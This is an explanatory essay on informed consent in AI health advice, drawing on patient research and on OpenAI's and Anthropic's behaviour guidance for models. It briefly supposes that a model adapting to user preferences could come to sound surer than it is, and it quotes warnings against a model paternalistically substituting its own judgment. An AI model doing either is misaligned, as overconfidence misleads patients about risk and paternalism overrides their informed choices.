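Patients often say they want a choice. For *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups with 87 people between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants wanted to be able to refuse the use of AI in their care, see the reasons for its recommendations, and dispute or correct them. One wanted to know what the AI was observing so they could correct it if it was wrong, "rather than have them just collect data and make assumptions."

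That wish is a reason for the AI to state the facts its answer depends on, which is one of the least burdensome parts of the design for the user. If the AI says "I've assumed that you're under 60 and take no other medicines", the user can correct a specific assumption without knowing anything about medicine or AI.

Most of the same people also felt strongly that AI should not act on its own in a clinic, and they wanted clinicians to catch its mistakes and adapt its advice to each patient. They therefore wanted a say in decisions while a professional remained responsible, and were not asking to check the AI themselves. If they used AI at home, they would still have a say, but no professional would be there to catch its mistakes.

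Richardson and colleagues finished their interviews almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and their participants were an unusual group. About 93% were white, 87% had some college education, 45% had worked in healthcare or health science, and none reported any experience of AI affecting their care. People who now consult a chatbot every week may want something quite different.

Someone who would rather be told what to do can also be acting autonomously, because they have chosen to delegate the decision. In *Montgomery*, the court accepted that a patient may decide not to hear about the risks. A chatbot could offer a button labelled "Just tell me what you'd do". For the migraine question, it might then recommend trying the tablet for a month, with a one-line reason and the option to return to the comparison.

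But people can delegate sensibly only if they know roughly how reliable the delegate is. A patient who tells a doctor to decide can rely on the doctor's training and licence, and on someone being accountable. A chatbot's user has few such assurances, so the button shouldn't switch off everything else. It could remove the comparison and the figures but keep the question about emergencies, because almost nobody who delegates a choice between two treatments means to accept the risk of missing a brain haemorrhage.

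### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Together these come close to the three conditions of informed consent.

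The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dealt more directly with medical errors. It gave wrong medication doses as an example of mistakes in carrying out a task, and its ways to reduce the damage included expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need for "their own informed decisions". OpenAI also made as many of its instructions as possible into defaults that users could override, to avoid being paternalistic.

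OpenAI's updated Model Spec covers in more detail what a model should do when a user's request may not match what they would want after some thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise information or consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people that they are making a mistake but letting them make it.

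This fits OpenAI's earlier explanation of its approach in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. OpenAI gave human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons.

For the migraine question, the guidance favours telling the lorry driver about drowsiness and then accepting their choice. It is less helpful when a user types "just tell me what to take", because faithfulness to the user's request supports a short answer, while human agency may support including the comparison. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and he thinks many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to show how a model should resolve hard cases.

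OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that the model's style can adapt to what people prefer. In the experiment with "I'm not sure, but", people were less willing to use the system that hedged in the first person, even though its hedges made their answers more accurate. A model that adapts fully to such preferences could come to sound surer than it is. The honesty requirement should prevent that, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

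Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec relies on principles and rules of action, according to Mowshowitz. The difference could matter in health advice. Outsiders can test a rule such as "present close options evenly" by asking a thousand questions and reading the answers. A model that relies on good character has more freedom to adapt when one frightened person needs a single instruction and another wants every figure, but users and auditors will find its behavior harder to predict. Both documents describe what a developer intends, so the chatbot's actual answers still need to be tested.

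### Questions of fact and questions of value

Experiments could settle a good part of each dispute, but not all of it.

| Dispute | What data could show | What would still depend on values |
|---|---|---|
| Does detail overwhelm people? | How many miss the urgent instruction as answers get longer | How many misses to accept so that others get the detail they want |
| Do checks favour the well educated? | How many errors each group catches | Whether a wider gap is acceptable if every group is better off |
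| Are compulsory pauses paternalistic? | How many dangerous decisions they prevent, and how much time they take | Whether anyone may slow down an informed adult who objects |
| Does order steer choice? | How many people choose differently when the order changes | Which goal, if any, justifies a deliberate order |
| Should a chatbot decide when users ask it to? | How many want this, and how many later regret it | Whether a company may accept that role when nobody is accountable for each decision |

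Researchers can measure whether choices fit people's values. They could ask people in advance how many drowsy days would be as bad as one migraine day, then show them either the comparison or the single recommendation. People who answer "more than two" should mostly choose the tablet, and people who answer "fewer than two" should mostly choose the painkiller. If 80% of choices matched people's earlier answers after the comparison and 55% did after the recommendation, the comparison would have helped people choose for themselves. None of the chatbot trials described so far used this measure. They measured how often people chose the level of care doctors considered right, which suits emergencies but can't show whether someone chose well between two reasonable treatments.

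The hardest disagreement is about a user who understands the advice and still chooses what looks like the wrong option. Suppose someone gets chest discomfort when they climb stairs. The chatbot explains that this could be angina and that they should speak to a doctor today. They reply that they understand, but they are caring for a dying parent and will go next week. One view is that the chatbot should accept this, explain which symptoms require an ambulance, and help them book the appointment. Another is that it should keep pressing, because a person under that much strain may not be weighing the risk as they normally would. A trial could measure how many people in this position would go sooner if the chatbot pressed them, and how many would stop talking to it, but it couldn't settle how much pressure a chatbot should be allowed to put on someone who has already given an answer.
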